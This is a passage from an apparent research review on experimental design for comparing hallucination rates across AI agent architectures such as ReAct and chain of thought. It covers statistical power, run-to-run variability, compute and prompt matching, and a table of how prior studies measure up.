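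Testing both agents on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed to compare their hallucination rates. If the better agent hallucinates only on questions where the other one does too, about 96 questions are enough to distinguish a 6% rate from a 14% rate. If their errors are unrelated, using the same questions doesn't reduce the number needed.

Counting claims instead of runs overstates the amount of evidence, because claims in one run tend to be right or wrong together. Ten runs of 22 claims each contain 220 claims, but with a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same run, they carry about as much information as 42 independent claims. Results on related tasks are also correlated. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 19% of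 simulations, and grouping them by project reduced this to 3.5%.

### Variation from run to run

The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University, measures this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the team ran 15 models five times on each task in the GAIA question set and in a simulated customer-service test. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, its consistency score is

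(2p − 1)²

Five successes or five failures score 1 for consistency, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, even the newest, although the team had turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change a run. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* also reports that their use of tokens and computing time varied widely.

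HAL measured task success, so its figures don't directly show how much hallucination varies, but the same statistical reasoning applies. Suppose Iris has a 20% chance of hallucinating on each of 50 questions. One pass through them could easily produce a rate from 10% to 30%. Averaging five passes narrows the range to about 15% to 25%. But the extra passes provide no information about other questions, so asking 50 questions five times is no substitute for asking 250 different ones.

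HAL used only one scaffold per benchmark, which for GAIA was a ReAct-style loop. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could have quite different reliability profiles.

### Compute, prompts, tools and versions

Changing the architecture usually changes the amount of computation too. A seven-step loop makes several model calls where a direct answer needs one, so part of its advantage may come from the extra calls. When Liu and colleagues tested models as auditors, having GPT-5 read a run one step at a time raised its success at finding the faulty step from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. A fair test would give each method the same token limit and let the one that needs fewer tokens use the rest, for example on a vote among several answers.

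Researchers can also bias a comparison if they tune the prompts for their own method more than those for the baseline. Suppose six prompts all have a true hallucination rate of 10%, and a team tries each on 100 questions. The best of the six will show a rate of about 6% on average, by chance. Each method should therefore get the same number of tuning attempts, on questions that the final test does not use. The wording of tasks can also affect a comparison. When HAL gave its agents five paraphrases of each task, some models' success rates changed much more than others'.

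The tools available to each architecture also need to match, which is hard to achieve. In *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, Murphy and colleagues limited single-shot retrieval to one paragraph because each search by the ReAct agent also returned one. This equalized the amount of text retrieved per search but not per run, since the agent could search again. A stricter test would use the same document collection for each architecture and limit the total text each can retrieve.

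All arms of a comparison should use the same version of the model and the same software at about the same time. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, Mohammadi's judge that was given only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of cases, depending on the type. With the same prompt on newer software for running models, the range was 20% to 26%. If one architecture is scored in the spring and another in the autumn, readers could mistake a change like this for an effect of the architecture.

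### A design that could answer the question

To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of search, an experiment needs at least four arms that use the same model:

| Arm | Written reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | No |
| Act-only | No | Yes |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes |

If h is the hallucination rate in each arm, the effect of reasoning is h_CoT − h_direct without search and h_ReAct − h_act with it. The difference between these two effects shows whether search changes what reasoning does:

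(h_ReAct − h_act) − (h_CoT − h_direct)

A negative interaction would mean that reasoning is more helpful, or less harmful, when the model can search. Detecting an interaction of a given size takes about twice as many runs per arm as detecting a simple difference of that size. A fifth arm could give the model all the pages that a ReAct run retrieved, in a single prompt. If the model hallucinated as rarely in that arm as it did with ReAct, the benefit would come from the retrieved text, not the loop.

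In a fair comparison, every arm would have the same token limit and the option to abstain, with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in advance. Some questions should have no answer in the document collection, so that some searches fail.

Checking claims without knowing which architecture produced them takes some preparation, because a ReAct run is easy to recognize. Researchers could extract the claims from all the runs, mix them together and give the checkers each claim with the evidence the model had. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information as the model judge but without seeing its verdicts, so the judge could not influence them. Hiding the architecture does not make a judge equally accurate on short and long runs, so each architecture would still need its own random sample of human checks.

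Auditing five arms of 217 runs by hand would mean checking 1,085 runs. The 20 runs that Zhan and colleagues audited contained about 8,800 claims, actions and other units to check. If these runs had as many units each, one pass at just ten seconds per unit would take about 1,300 hours. HotpotQA runs are much shorter than research reports and would take far less time. Using a model as the judge, with humans checking part of each arm, would reduce the work further.

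### How the main studies measure up

The table compares the main studies with this design. It omits budget because the arm that reasoned or searched more could also use more computation in nearly all of them. It also omits blinding because programs or models did most of the grading.

| Study | Same model in each arm | Reasoning and tools varied separately | Abstention counted separately | What the grader checked |
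|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (ReAct) | Yes | For scores, but not for labelled runs | No | Whole runs, by hand |
| Murphy and colleagues | Yes | Partly, with no reasoning-only arm | No | Final answers |
| Barkley and van der Merwe | Yes, within each set of tests | Partly | In some prompting tests | Final answers |
| Yao and colleagues (reasoning models) | Rarely | Reasoning only | No | Final answers |
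| Yin and colleagues | In some comparisons | Reasoning only | Declining was the only right response | Whole responses |
| Bhat and colleagues | Yes | Reasoning only, probably | No | Answers |
| Chandradevan and colleagues | Yes | No, only the search tool's reports changed | Yes | Final answers and some reasoning |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes, for two models | Search only | In a separate test | Individual claims |
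| Liu and colleagues | No | No | No, and runs cut off without an answer were removed | Whole runs, by hand |
| Zhan and colleagues | No | No | On impossible questions | Individual claims and actions |

The 2022 ReAct study included all four arms but labelled runs from only two. Repeating it with a current model and labelling runs from every arm would fill the largest gap in the table.
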